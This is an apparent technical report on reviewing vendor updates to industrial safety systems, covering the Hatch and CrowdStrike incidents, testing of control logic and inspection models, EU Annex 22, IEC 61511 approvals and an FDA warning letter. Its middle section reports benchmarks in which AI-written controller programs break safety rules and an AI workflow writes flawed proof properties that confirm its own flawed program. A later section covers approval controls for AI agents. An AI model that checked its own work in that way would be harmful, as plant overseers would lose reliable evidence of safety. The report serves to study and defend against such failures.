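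A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the Hatch plant's technology, said that the emergency systems had performed as designed. But the update triggered them unnecessarily and kept the unit offline for two days. Weiss told Krebs that such a shutdown costs about $1 million a day in replacement electricity, and that something can always go wrong when the safety systems have to act.

### A faulty file on millions of computers

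CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack, and it regularly sends out small files that update what the software looks for. On 19 July 2024 it sent one "as part of regular operations" (CrowdStrike, *Channel File 291 Incident*, 2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of Windows devices and traced the crash to a new type of detection rule with 21 inputs. The program on customers' computers supplied only 20, so it crashed when the new file required the 21st.

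CrowdStrike's automatic validator checked the file but missed the defect, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024). The program also lacked a simple check to stop it from reading more inputs than it had. CrowdStrike added this check six days after the crash, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

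Weiss writes in Control Global that, in industrial plants, the update affected Windows computers that ran control-room screens, stored process data and held engineering tools, though the effects were less noticeable than in offices. He blames both the vendor and the plants, which he argues should have tested the file away from production or waited several days before installing it.

Customers seem to have had little control over the type of file that caused the CrowdStrike crash. Cybersecurity News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* (2024) lists such control among the remedies that followed. An operating company could still have kept the software off its control-room computers, or kept those computers off the internet. By installing and connecting the software, it in effect approved every future file in advance.

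### The missing AI case

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public investigation of a plant accident or near miss that followed an update to an industrial AI model. The vial inspection system and the foundry are hypothetical examples. The case for reviewing model updates therefore rests on how models work and on the history of ordinary software.

The absence is some evidence that such updates have not yet caused a major disaster, since investigators would probably have examined the control software after one. It is much weaker evidence that they have not caused smaller failures. Weiss told Krebs that the Hatch incident became public only because the NRC documents every unusual event at nuclear plants, while other industries keep theirs private. Even then, the first notice did not mention the update. A missed crack is even harder to trace because the casting may fail years later at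 another company, and by then the vendor may no longer have the version of the model that passed it.

There may also be few cases because there have been few opportunities. If most industrial models only advise people or predict maintenance needs, a bad update will usually waste someone's time rather than remove a layer of protection. A clean record would then be weak evidence of what happens when models take over alarms and interlocks.

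### The argument for plant review

The argument that plants should review vendor updates themselves has four premises: vendors release updates faster than plants can test them, vendors test the product but not each site where it is installed, a change can disable a safeguard without any visible fault, and one release can reach many sites at once. If all four are true, plants that rely on the vendor's testing will sometimes run without a safeguard and not know it, and many of them will do so at the same time.

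IFS, for example, used to issue large releases every two to three years, with quarterly updates in between. Its cloud product now gets new features twice a year and fixes every month. Plants have not sped up to match. Chigullapally and colleagues note that installing an update often means halting production, so plants delay or skip patches.

But a plant does not have to install everything a vendor releases. Bruno Armond Crepaldi of ADISRA, which makes control-room software, told Labs that his company often recommends staying one Windows release behind, so that others find the early faults. Endress+Hauser lets customers buy its instruments with older software versions. IFS sells business software, too, and its monthly schedule is poor evidence about safety controllers. The premise is convincing for hosted services and for Windows computers with an internet connection. It is weak for a controller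 that nobody outside the plant can reach, provided the plant can tolerate the known faults in the old version. (If one of those faults is a security hole, waiting has dangers of its own.)

Hatch is the best example of a plant-specific problem that vendor testing can miss. The synchronising software may have worked as its developer intended, but it caused a shutdown because of what the plant had connected to it, which the developer could hardly have tested. Automation vendors test new Microsoft patches against their own products, and Dan Malyszko, an engineer at the integrator Malisko, told Labs that their procedures are rigorous. However, a vendor's laboratory will not normally have a particular plant's alarm limits, old drivers and improvised network links.

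A plant's own test may catch defects that the vendor misses, even though the vendor has more specialists, more equipment and fault reports from every customer. CrowdStrike's specialists missed a defect that crashed computers outright, and starting one spare machine with the new file would probably have exposed it. But a plant may have only one engineer and no spare controller, and Keith Mandachit of Huffman Engineering told Labs that organisations would have a separate test environment "in an ideal world". In the pipeline case, even the SCADA vendor's help was not enough to reproduce the fault. The plant can still concentrate on what the vendor cannot see, such as whether this reactor's alarm still sounds at 8 bar and whether anything else depends on the computer that is about to restart, without repeating the vendor's work.

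The incidents give the least support to the premise about invisible faults. Hatch shut down, CrowdStrike's customers had their computers crash, and Olympic's control-room operators noticed within minutes that their commands had stopped working. Labs's engineers also mostly describe visible trouble, such as an application that crashed after an update and ran again once they uninstalled the update. Someone could fairly conclude that bad updates usually cause problems people notice.

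There are two reasons to doubt this. People report the faults they can see, so a collection of incidents will contain few hidden ones. Safeguards are also rarely needed. In the reactor, ordinary control fails once in ten years on average, so an alarm could be missing for a decade before anyone needed it. Olympic's relief valve shows how a hardware fault can stay hidden. A mechanic adjusted the valve's pilot, the part that triggers it, then tested the pilot several times, and each time it seemed to work. After the accident, investigators found that the valve stayed shut even at nearly 800 pounds per square inch, well above its setting of 650.

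Regular testing and automatic diagnostics limit how long a fault can stay hidden. Diagnostics are good at finding a broken sensor or a dead processor, but they would not flag a trip point of 20 bar, because it is a valid number. A full test with real pressures would find it, but if the plant runs that test once a year, a fault that occurs at a random time will last six months on average. With both layers gone, the chance of an accident before the test is about 5 percent, not counting the relief valve.

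The CrowdStrike crash leaves little doubt that one release can reach many sites at once. Control systems have the same weakness because, as Weiss points out, a few vendors supply every industry worldwide. If all thousand reactors in an industry received the update that restores factory settings, and it removed only the alarm, the industry should expect one accident a year instead of one every ten years. If the update also raised the trip point, the industry should expect 100 a year. In practice the first few accidents would presumably lead to a recall, but by then every other plant would have been running the same risk.

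The best objection is that good updates spread as fast as bad ones, and most updates may well make plants safer. Many repair faults, including faults in safeguards, and a plant that holds back such an update keeps the fault. The vendor can also send a correction to everyone after the first few crashes or accidents.

Even if most vendor updates make a plant safer, that may not justify installing them without review. Suppose that 99 updates out of 100 each cut a plant's accident rate by a tenth, and that the other one silences an alarm and raises the rate tenfold. The average effect is a reduction of only about 1 percent, because the bad update cancels nearly all the benefit of the rest. If the bad update also defeats the interlock and raises the rate a thousandfold, the average accident rate is almost eleven times what it was before. These proportions are invented, and nobody has published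 real ones for industrial safeguards. A review must catch the rare update that removes protection, without delaying repairs so long that the plant would have been better off installing everything.

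## Validating updated logic and updated models

A plant needs a test that catches the rare update that removes protection. Engineers use verification to check that software matches its specification, and validation to check that the changed system keeps the plant safe in real use. In the reactor, the specification sets the pressure alarm at 8 bar. If the cooling fails, the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar a minute, so the control-room operator has 20 minutes before the vessel passes its safe limit of 12 bar. Then the plant switches to a feedstock that makes the pressure climb twice as fast. An updated alarm that sounds at exactly 8 bar still passes verification, but it fails validation because the operator now has only 10 minutes.

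Machine-learning developers use the word "validation" differently. The glossary of the EU's draft Annex 22 defines a validation dataset as the data developers use to guide a model's training. A vendor who claims to have validated a new model may therefore mean only that its developers tuned it, so plant staff should ask what the validation involved.

### Updated control logic

Impact analysis comes first because it determines what else to test, but it depends on someone's prediction. At the Hatch nuclear plant, the engineer did not expect that restarting an office computer would reset data on the control system. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this dependence in *SemaPLC*, where an AI agent writes, tests and repairs programs for programmable logic controllers, and any edit to a program cancels all its earlier test results. They do this because even a small edit, such as a different starting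 value, can affect several checks. Repeating every test is easy on a computer but disruptive on a live plant, where a test may stop production. A sensible compromise is to rerun all the computer tests after each update and use the impact analysis to choose the site tests.

Regression testing runs the new version through the tests that the old version passed. How much the tests catch depends on what they measure. For example, the firmware update lengthened the filter on the reactor's pressure reading to two minutes. A technician who feeds in a steady signal of 8.5 bar and waits will eventually hear the alarm and record a pass. If the technician instead raises the signal by 0.2 bar a minute and times the alarm, it will sound about two minutes later than it did on the old version.

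Regression tests also tend to cover one fault at a time, and some mistakes appear only when faults are combined. One of Tu and colleagues' tasks, from a coking refinery, requires a program to output a setpoint of 500 when a flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter fails, with the transmitter fault taking priority. One AI-written program compiled without errors, but its source code shows that the low-flow value would overwrite the fault value whenever both conditions held. Testing every combination by hand is rarely possible. An interlock with 20 on/off inputs has more than a million combinations, and testing one a minute would take about two years of nonstop work.

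Simulation adds the plant's response by running the program with a model of the equipment. The program's commands move simulated valves and motors, and simulated sensors report the result back to it. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands come in the right order, so a test that checks only commands would miss the fault. An update that shortened the wait by half a second could introduce this fault into a program that had worked for years.

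The accuracy of a simulation depends on the accuracy of its plant model. PLCWorld leaves out contact forces and the bending of parts, and Kim and colleagues have not compared its responses with measurements from real equipment. A plant's own simulator can also become inaccurate as the plant changes, for example if a valve has slowed with age and nobody has corrected the model.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all the combinations at once. An engineer writes down a property, such as "the feed valve is never open above 10 bar", and a tool either proves that the program always satisfies it or finds a case where it does not. The proof covers only the properties someone wrote down. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 174 controllers for a simulated steel rolling mill and proved key safety properties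 for all of them. The best controller still stalled under operating conditions outside its normal range. The proofs could not reveal this because no property required the controller to make progress. The controller also exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller. The properties covered the controller's commands, not the forces those commands produced.

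Proof tools also have trouble with timing. Tu and colleagues checked 1,293 programs, and the tool could not decide a single property for the 32 that used a standard timer. This is a serious gap for alarms, which often use timers to ignore brief spikes.

Only a site test includes the real sensors, wiring and valves. A technician applies pressure to the reactor's transmitter and confirms that the alarm sounds at 8 bar, the interlock trips at 10 bar, and the feed valve closes in time. But nobody can let a reaction run out of control to see whether the interlock works, so a site test covers only a few stable conditions on one day. It may also require a bypass, which a technician can forget to remove.

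### Controller programs written by AI

An AI assistant in an engineering tool may have drafted some of the logic in an update. Kim and colleagues measured how well AI-written programs work in a simulated plant. Their 100 tasks draw on about 2,200 files from industrial projects. Half involve positioning machinery, and half involve moving workpieces. Easy tasks need one basic function, medium tasks need several functions within one job, and hard tasks need several independent jobs to share equipment. Each program runs under various permitted conditions, such as a slower gripper, with 473 cases in total across the tasks. Six language models each wrote three programs per task from a written description, without tools or a chance to correct mistakes.

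| Model | Success on easy tasks | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Safety violations, hard positioning tasks | Safety violations, hard handling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% | 65% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% | 75% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 19% | 63% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 51% | 1% | 50% | 62% |
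| GPT-4o | 9% | 1% | 0% | 38% | 57% |

A safety violation here means something like moving without a required interlock or sending two conflicting commands. The violation rates count only programs that could run, which skews the weaker models' rates in an unpredictable direction. A program can also complete its task while breaking a safety rule.

The success rates will date quickly because stronger models have come out since and few engineers would install a first draft. The finding that early checks caught so few problems will stay relevant longer. Of the GPT-5.5 cases whose programs passed a basic check of format and inputs, 37 percent failed the task or broke a safety rule. Successful compilation was not much better evidence that a program worked. Kim and colleagues also adapted four published workflows that generate a program and then check it, and used GPT-5.5 in all of them. In two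 of these, 40 and 44 percent of the cases with compiled programs went wrong.

Formal proof did better. One workflow, Agents4PLC, proved all its properties for 11 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety violations, though they may also have been the easier tasks. But one program that passed its proofs failed under every condition. Its task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver, where a sensor confirmed that the workpiece had arrived. The program waited for the sensor signal before opening the gripper, as if the signal meant that the receiver was ready. The workpiece could not arrive until the gripper opened, so the gripper never opened. The proof passed because the AI workflow had also written the properties, with the same mistake about what the sensor meant.

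This is the same independence problem as in the layer calculation. A proof adds little if the program and the property being proved reflect the same mistake, just as an alarm adds little if it shares a faulty sensor with the interlock. Whoever writes the tests for an AI-written update should work from the plant's safety requirements, without using the program or the AI's explanation of it.

Tu and colleagues found larger benefits from checking. They gave their system 65 tasks that required new logic to fit into an existing plant project, and compared each program's outputs over time with those of a hidden reference program. Across seven language models, an average of 89 percent of the programs compiled, but the average score for matching outputs was only 52 out of 100. The best rival system scored 31. With one of the models, the score rose from 23 with no checks to 30 with a review against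 the specification, 44 with compilation and 54 with tests on the running program. However, the scoring left out alarm and fault outputs, so the study provides little evidence about the outputs that matter most to a safeguard.

They also ran 117 smaller tasks, in which a program passed if a proof tool confirmed at least 80 percent of its properties. The average pass rate was 73 percent. This measure is strict in that it counts undecided properties as failures. But a program could pass while violating up to a fifth of its properties, possibly including the one that requires the feed valve to close.

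The benefit disappeared in PLCWorld, where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 55 percent of cases with an adapted version of SemaPLC and in 61 percent when it wrote the programs directly, a gap that may be due to chance. One possible reason for the lost benefit is that SemaPLC's own tests set the inputs by hand and read the outputs, whereas in PLCWorld the inputs depend on what the program has already done to the plant. The adaptation, or its limits on time and attempts, may also have weakened the system.

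Faster programming will increase the pressure to shorten validation. Tu and colleagues, many of whom work for the manufacturers Midea and KUKA, report that AI assistance cut development time for controller programs by an average of 45 percent across several internal projects. If site tests take as long as before, they become the slowest part of the job and the obvious place to save time.

### The EU's draft rules for trained models

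An engineer who sees an interlock trip at 10.1 bar but not at 9.9 can read the code and conclude that it also trips at 12. Nobody can read a trained image model's parameters that way, so the plant has to judge the model by its performance on a sample of cases.

The draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, describes how a medicines manufacturer should validate AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It excludes adaptive and generative models from such uses. ISPE objects that dividing all uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies a range of risks. The rules would not bind a foundry or a refinery, but either could apply most of them to an inspection model.

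The final text of Annex 22 had not appeared by early November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a consultation draft. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) had counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 instead. Some of the substance is also undecided. In *Good manufacturing practice*, for a workshop in summer 2026, EMA asked experts how the safeguards around a model could stay effective through updates, retraining and drift.

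Under the draft, testing starts with a description of the model's intended use, including the inputs the model will receive and their rare variations. Someone with expert knowledge of the process must approve this description before acceptance testing. Where relevant, the manufacturer also divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, or type and severity of defect. Each subgroup may have its own pass mark.

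Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online of what can happen when results are not checked by subgroup. A drug company used a model to rate the risk of production problems from written descriptions. At one site, it rated every problem medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave lower ratings to descriptions that lacked words such as "sterile", so it rated some high-risk problems low. Each rating looked plausible to the staff who approved it, and Bhandari's team found the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company had extended the unchanged model to a use that nobody had tested, and it now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a new site.

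The draft also requires the pass marks to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. For an update, the natural comparison is the old version. A plant can make this comparison only if it has measured how many defects its present inspection misses.

The test data must be independent, meaning that developers have not used it to build the model. A manufacturer that takes the test data from a larger collection must set it aside before training begins, keep the developers away from it and log everyone who opens it. With few exceptions, the physical objects used for testing must also be different from those used for training. If a foundry photographs each cracked casting ten times, trains the model on some of the photographs and tests it on the rest, the model may just recognise castings from its training data. The draft also advises against using AI to generate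 test data. Manufacturers may want to do this for rare defects, but an artificial image may lack whatever makes the real defect hard to see.

During testing, the manufacturer should record which features of the input led to each decision, for example with a heat map over the image. If most of the cracked castings in the training set came from one mould, the model might learn to recognise the mould number instead of the cracks. It could still score well in a test that used castings from the same mould, but the heat map would highlight the number.

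Once the model is in service, the manufacturer must decide whether to retest after any change to the model, the system around it or the process, and must fully justify any decision not to. This rule would cover new lamps over a production line, even if the model stays the same. By contrast, OSHA's letter on replacements in kind required no file to prove an exemption. The draft also requires the manufacturer to review the documentation for a supplier's model as it would its own, so a release note reading "improved detection" would not be enough.

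### How many defective items a test needs

The draft says that each subgroup needs enough test items for "adequate statistical confidence", but gives no number. A plant can work one out. Suppose a model misses a proportion *p* of defective items. The chance that it misses none of *n* items, drawn at random, is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the model passes such a test without a miss, the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Any higher miss rate would have produced a perfect result less than one time in 20. The limit is close to 3/*n* unless the sample is very small. The last column shows how long the foundry from the earlier example, with 10 cracked castings a day, would need to collect the sample if it found every one:

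| Defective items tested, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Days to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 |
| 29 | 10% | 3 |
| 100 | 3% | 10 |
| 299 | 1% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100 |

To show a miss rate below 1 percent, the foundry therefore needs to test 299 cracked castings without a miss. Testing five types of defect separately would require 1,495 defective castings. The rarest type determines how long it takes to collect them. If one type appears once every ten days, collecting 299 examples takes more than eight years, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model many times.

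Even a good model is also likely to fail a test that requires a perfect result. A model that misses only 1 defect in 1,000, ten times better than the target, would fail the five-part test 78 percent of the time. If the foundry allows up to two misses per type, it needs 628 items of each type, or 3,140 in all, to support the same claim. That model would pass this larger test 88 percent of the time. The foundry has to set the number of items and permitted misses beforehand. If it keeps adding castings after each miss until the result looks acceptable, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

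Photographs of the same casting do not count as separate items, so 3,000 pictures of 300 castings are much closer to a sample of 300. The sample also has to resemble real production. Most collections overrepresent cracks that staff found easily, because they don't include the cracks that staff missed.

Reusing a test set for every new version saves years of collecting castings but gradually weakens the test. A version with a true miss rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of getting all 299 castings right by luck. If a vendor tries 20 such versions on the same castings and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The draft requires manufacturers to record how many times they have used each set. The foundry can also keep its test castings secret and tell the vendor only whether a version passed or failed, so the vendor cannot tune the next version to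 them.

### A better average and a lost defect

These sample sizes make it tempting for plants to test all defects together. The next table uses invented numbers to show why this is dangerous. A cold shut is a seam where two streams of molten metal met without joining.

| Defect | Castings in the test | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pores | 500 | 30 | 15 |
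| Trapped dirt | 300 | 20 | 10 |
| Surface cracks | 190 | 10 | 5 |
| Cold shuts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All defects | 1,000 | 60 | 40 |

The new version of the inspection model catches 96 percent of defects, up from 94 percent, but misses every cold shut. This could happen if the vendor retrained the model on thousands of new pictures that included no cold shuts. A foundry with a single pass mark of 95 percent would reject the old version and accept the new one. Measuring overall accuracy, which also counts sound castings, would hide the loss further. If 10 of 10,000 castings are cracked, a model that accepts every casting is right 99.9 percent of the time.

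Separate results for each defect would reveal the problem even though the foundry has only ten cold shuts. Ten castings are too few to prove that a model is reliable, since a model that catches all ten could still have a miss rate of 26 percent. But they are enough to expose a version that can no longer detect the defect. A model that misses half of all cold shuts would catch all ten only about one time in a thousand. So a foundry that cannot collect 299 examples should still keep every example of a rare defect it finds and test each new version on all of them. The draft calls for manufacturers to keep test data and, where relevant, the physical objects, which makes this testing possible.

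### Running the new version alongside the old

A plant can also run both versions at once on the same live data, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. Engineers examine the cases in which the two disagree. In the earlier foundry example, where the old model caught 9 of the 10 cracked castings a day and the new one only 7, at least two cracked castings a day would be among the disagreements, and anyone who examined them would see the problem within a week. The run would also show whether the new model is fast enough for the line and how many good castings it rejects under the factory's real lighting.

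If both versions miss the same crack, they agree, so the casting never reaches the list. The only way to find such cracks is to examine castings that both versions accepted, which is slow here because the old model accepts about 9,900 castings a day and only one of them is cracked. Engineers who cut open accepted castings at random would need to destroy thousands to find one crack.

The plant learns least about rare events from parallel running. The reactor's pressure rises dangerously only once in ten years on average, so a three-month trial of a new alarm model would have a 2.5 percent chance of including such an event. Three months without an alarm would show that the model does not raise false alarms, which is useful, but a model that could never sound the alarm would produce the same result.

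Control logic also poses a difficulty because its commands change its later inputs. Once the old version opens a valve that the new version would have kept shut, the plant responds to the open valve, and the rest of the trial does not show what the new version would have caused. An interlock that only monitors for high pressure is easier to compare, at least until it acts.

When events are too rare to wait for, the plant has to supply them for testing. Engineers can replay recordings of past pressure rises through the new alarm, feed artificial ones into a simulator, or use records from other sites. One reactor would need about 3,000 years to produce 299 dangerous pressure rises, but a thousand similar reactors would produce them in three years. A vendor that collects such records from its customers can test an alarm model against far more real events than any one plant can. The plant still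 has to check that its own reactor behaves like those in the records.

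## What a sign-off certifies and who may give it

Someone has to decide what to do with the evidence from tests. The foundry whose new model caught all 299 cracked castings still has to decide whether that is good enough and when to switch to it. If the foundry records both decisions as one signature under the word "approved", nobody can tell later which question the signer answered.

### Four decisions behind one word

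Suppose a shift supervisor signs a permit so that a technician can load new firmware into the reactor's controller. The supervisor has checked that the reactor is shut down and that nobody else is working on it, but hasn't seen any test results. By evening the firmware is running, and the night shift assumes that someone has approved it because there is a signature on file, though only the supervisor signed.

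A plant can prevent this by recording four approvals separately:

| Approval | What the signer decides | What the signer must know | Who normally signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin work | Whether the technician may start now | The state of the process, which safeguards will be out of action, and what replaces them meanwhile | Shift supervisor |
| Acceptance of test evidence | Whether the changed system meets its safety requirements | The requirements, how the tests ran, and what they left out | An engineer who did not design the change |
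| Acceptance of remaining risk | Whether the plant can live with what the tests left uncertain | The consequences of a failure, the other layers of protection, and the company's risk targets | Site manager, or someone else with the authority to refuse |
| Release into service | Whether the safeguard may now protect the running process | That the installed version is the tested one, that no bypass remains, and that staff know what has changed | Manager of the unit |

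Job titles vary, and at a small plant one person may give two of these approvals.

The remaining risk is easy to overlook because it can appear in a test report without anyone accepting it. An engineer can calculate that a model that caught all ten cold shuts in a test could still miss 26 percent of future ones. Whether to accept that risk depends on what a cold shut would do inside a relief valve and whether a later inspection would catch it. The person who decides should have the power to stop production.

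Release depends on the physical state of the plant. After validation and before the hazards return, the first edition of IEC 61511 (2003) requires staff to return every bypass to normal, set the isolation valves for startup, clear out test materials, and remove any "forces", the commands that hold an input or output at a fixed value during a test. A force left in place can disable an interlock even if its software is correct.

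### What IEC 61511 requires for a modification

The first edition sets out a sequence for modifying a safety instrumented system. The operating company must already have a procedure for authorising and controlling changes. Someone describes the work and the hazards it may affect, and an impact analysis follows. Nobody may begin the modification without authorisation. Qualified people then carry it out, and the company informs and trains everyone affected.

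The company must keep a record of the reason for the change, the impact analysis, all approvals and the configuration history. The record also covers tests showing that the change works and tests showing that it has not harmed the parts nobody meant to modify. The second set of tests is especially important for vendor updates, because new firmware may replace far more code than the release notes describe.

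The first edition calls for a full proof test after any change to the application logic, but allows partial testing if a review supports it. In a podcast recorded in December 2025, Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a contributor to the US committee on the standard, says that nearly everyone tests only the code they changed. He argues that in theory they should test everything, because loading a program can itself introduce a fault. Testing everything is realistic for a small controller but difficult for one with a few hundred inputs and outputs, so the more sophisticated companies keep a spare controller for testing.

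The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, tightened several of these rules, including the exemption for replacement in kind. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the replacement must be either an exact duplicate or an approved substitution that requires no modification to the installed system. A different part that fits therefore still needs approval to qualify as a replacement in kind.

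The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, an evidence-based judgement of whether the system achieves the risk reduction the plant needs. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), validation shows that the system meets its written safety requirements, while assessors also judge whether those requirements are complete and sufficient. Suppose the requirements for the reactor's interlock give a trip point of 10 bar but no time limit for closing the feed valve. An update that makes the valve close far too slowly would still meet them. An assessor should notice the missing limit, and the association reports that assessors commonly find such gaps, including in the required speed of response.

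For a modification, the assessment must start before work begins on site, because the work itself can create hazards. The assessor can finish only after the plant has revalidated whatever changed. A minor modification may need a single assessment, while a large one may need several stages. Bratt (2015), a member of the standard's committee, reports in *Changes in IEC 61511 edition 2* that the second edition also requires the assessor to consider the impact analysis. The presentation is based on the edition's final draft.

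Assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Qualified acceptance is useful when a plant makes a change without stopping production, because full validation may not be feasible. The assessor then has to judge whether the partial tests are enough for the risk. The association concedes that one part of the assessment, judging how well people prevented avoidable errors, is "highly subjective", which is one reason the choice of assessor matters so much.

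### Competence and independence

IEC 61511 requires everyone involved to be competent in the work they answer for. Its list of considerations includes knowledge of the process, the technology, the sensors and valves, safety engineering, the law and the consequences of a failure, as well as the novelty and complexity of the technology. The list was advisory in the first edition, but the second made it mandatory and, as Bratt explains, added a written procedure for managing competence and periodic assessments of it.

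An engineer with twenty years of experience in interlocks may never have evaluated a trained model. If a model inspects castings for relief valves, the plant may need two people to accept the evidence. A metallurgist knows which defects are dangerous, and a data specialist can check whether any test castings were also in the training data. Neither can do the other's part, so the sign-off record should state which part each accepted.

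The 61508 Association observes that the most serious failures to comply tend to be in areas that nobody addressed, and that people working beyond their experience often do not realise what they don't know. It therefore expects whoever is accountable for an assessment to be an expert who can think beyond a checklist.

The first edition requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. For a vendor update, the designers include the vendor's developers and the plant engineer who chose the settings. That engineer is likely to repeat any wrong assumption when checking the work. A small plant can borrow an engineer from another site or hire a consultant.

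Independence from the design does not protect an assessor from commercial pressure. An assessor whose own manager is waiting to restart production meets the minimum but may find it hard to recommend rejection. The standard leaves the degree of independence to the plant's planning, so the plant can require an assessor who reports to someone else. (Independence also does not guarantee that a reviewer will notice an error.)

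AI tools raise the same problem. Under the first edition, development tools used for safety work need their own assessment, and its depth depends on how the tool affects safety. This presumably covers an AI assistant that drafts interlock logic. A system that wrote an update should not approve it either. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design that bars AI agents, however reliable their past work, from starting an approval that needs several people.

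### A signer who did not know the rules

A recent case shows what happens when the person in charge lacks the knowledge to check an AI system's work. In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, found that the company had broken the rules by failing to review those documents for accuracy and compliance.

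The company had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which the law requires. When investigators pointed this out, the owner replied, according to the letter, that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. Only someone who already knew the rules could have noticed this omission, because checking each sentence the AI had written would not have revealed it.

If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, FDA requires an authorised human representative of the company's quality unit to review and clear any output. The law firm DLA Piper, in *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), says FDA had not previously cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI in its manufacturing duties.

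The case is extreme. Inspectors also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, so it would probably have failed the inspection even without AI. The letter also concerns documents rather than updates to a safeguard. But the remedy would apply equally well to an AI-written change to an interlock, provided the authorised person is also competent, because the same owner, given a form to sign, would still not have known what was missing.

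### Why a vendor's certificate is not enough

FDA also faulted the company for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. An operating company can make the same mistake by relying on a software vendor's certificate, which may be accurate without showing that the plant is protected.

ProcessOnline gives an example from Schneider Electric, which sells safety systems. A small refinery had designed a protective function for a heater, assuming that low fuel-gas pressure would trigger it about once in 30 years. That rate called for safety integrity level 1. Budget cuts later reduced maintenance of a gas filter from once a quarter to once a year, the filter clogged more often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. At that actual rate, the refinery needed level 3. The safety system had not changed since installation,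 and every device in it had passed its regular tests. Certificates for the individual devices would therefore have remained valid even though the protection was inadequate.

Certificates also come with conditions that only the plant can meet. Marszal points out that the safety manuals of several well-known controllers certified to level 2 prohibit leaving the programming computer connected while the process is running. Plant staff who file the certificate without reading the manual may be breaking these conditions every day.

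An engineer who accepts the test evidence can still rely on a vendor's certificate after checking that it covers the version in question. The other three approvals depend on facts about the plant that the vendor does not have, such as whether the reactor is shut down today or how much risk the company will accept.

### What makes an approval specific

An approval is specific if a stranger could use the record to work out exactly what the signer allowed. It needs to identify:

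- the exact software version and settings
- the evidence the signer saw
- any conditions
- the date when the approval expires
- the way back to the last approved version

IEC 61511 already requires the validation record to identify the versions of the hardware and software under test, and the company to have procedures that keep unauthorised items out of service.

Version numbers are a weak identifier because two controllers can both run version 4.2 with different alarm limits. A better one is a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file's entire contents. Changing a single character changes the code. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, use fingerprints to control an AI agent that builds business dashboards. When a person approves a database query, the approval applies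 to the fingerprint of that query and its settings. If the agent changes even the date range, it needs a new approval. The software also deletes each approval after one use, whether or not the query succeeded.

The prototype handles test results in the same way. A successful test produces a receipt with the fingerprint of the finished report, and the system blocks the preview of any report that no longer matches its receipt. A plant could do this with validation, so that editing one alarm limit after the site test would automatically cancel the test result. The prototype handled all ten deliberate faults as intended, including a change made after approval. This was a small test in an office application, but the mechanism is simple and does not depend on what the file controls. The plant does need access to the file, so for a model on a vendor's server, it can only record the version the vendor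 reports.

A fingerprint identifies a change but does not show its contents, so the approver also needs to see what is different. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes such a review for AI agents that manage cloud software. The agent's request waits while a person sees who asked for the action, why, its exact settings, and a preview of the differences it would make. The approval covers only that action and expires.

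*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a catalogue of permitted security actions for industrial plants. Each entry lists the equipment affected, the side effects, the approval required, the maximum duration and the rollback procedure. Increasing passive logging on one named gateway for 30 minutes qualifies as an action, but blocking "suspicious traffic" qualifies only if someone specifies which traffic, between which machines, for how long and with whose approval. Ghanem tested the system as a whole against simulated attacks, so the results do not show whether better-defined approvals lead to better decisions.

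A sign-off should expire because the plant keeps changing. If an engineer approves an update in January and nobody installs it until June, the feedstock, sensors or neighbouring software may have changed since the assessment. Approval to keep running an inspection model should also expire, so that someone has to check for drift before renewing it.

### Why "allow updates" is not a sign-off

Many programs need permission only once to install updates. Someone who gives it approves every future version, as CrowdStrike's customers in effect did. That person has no version to record, no test result to read and no way to know what state the plant will be in when an update arrives. The permission usually has no expiry date.

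The risk also accumulates. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that one update in 100 removes protection, and that the vendor issues one a month. Over five years, the chance of receiving at least one such update is:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

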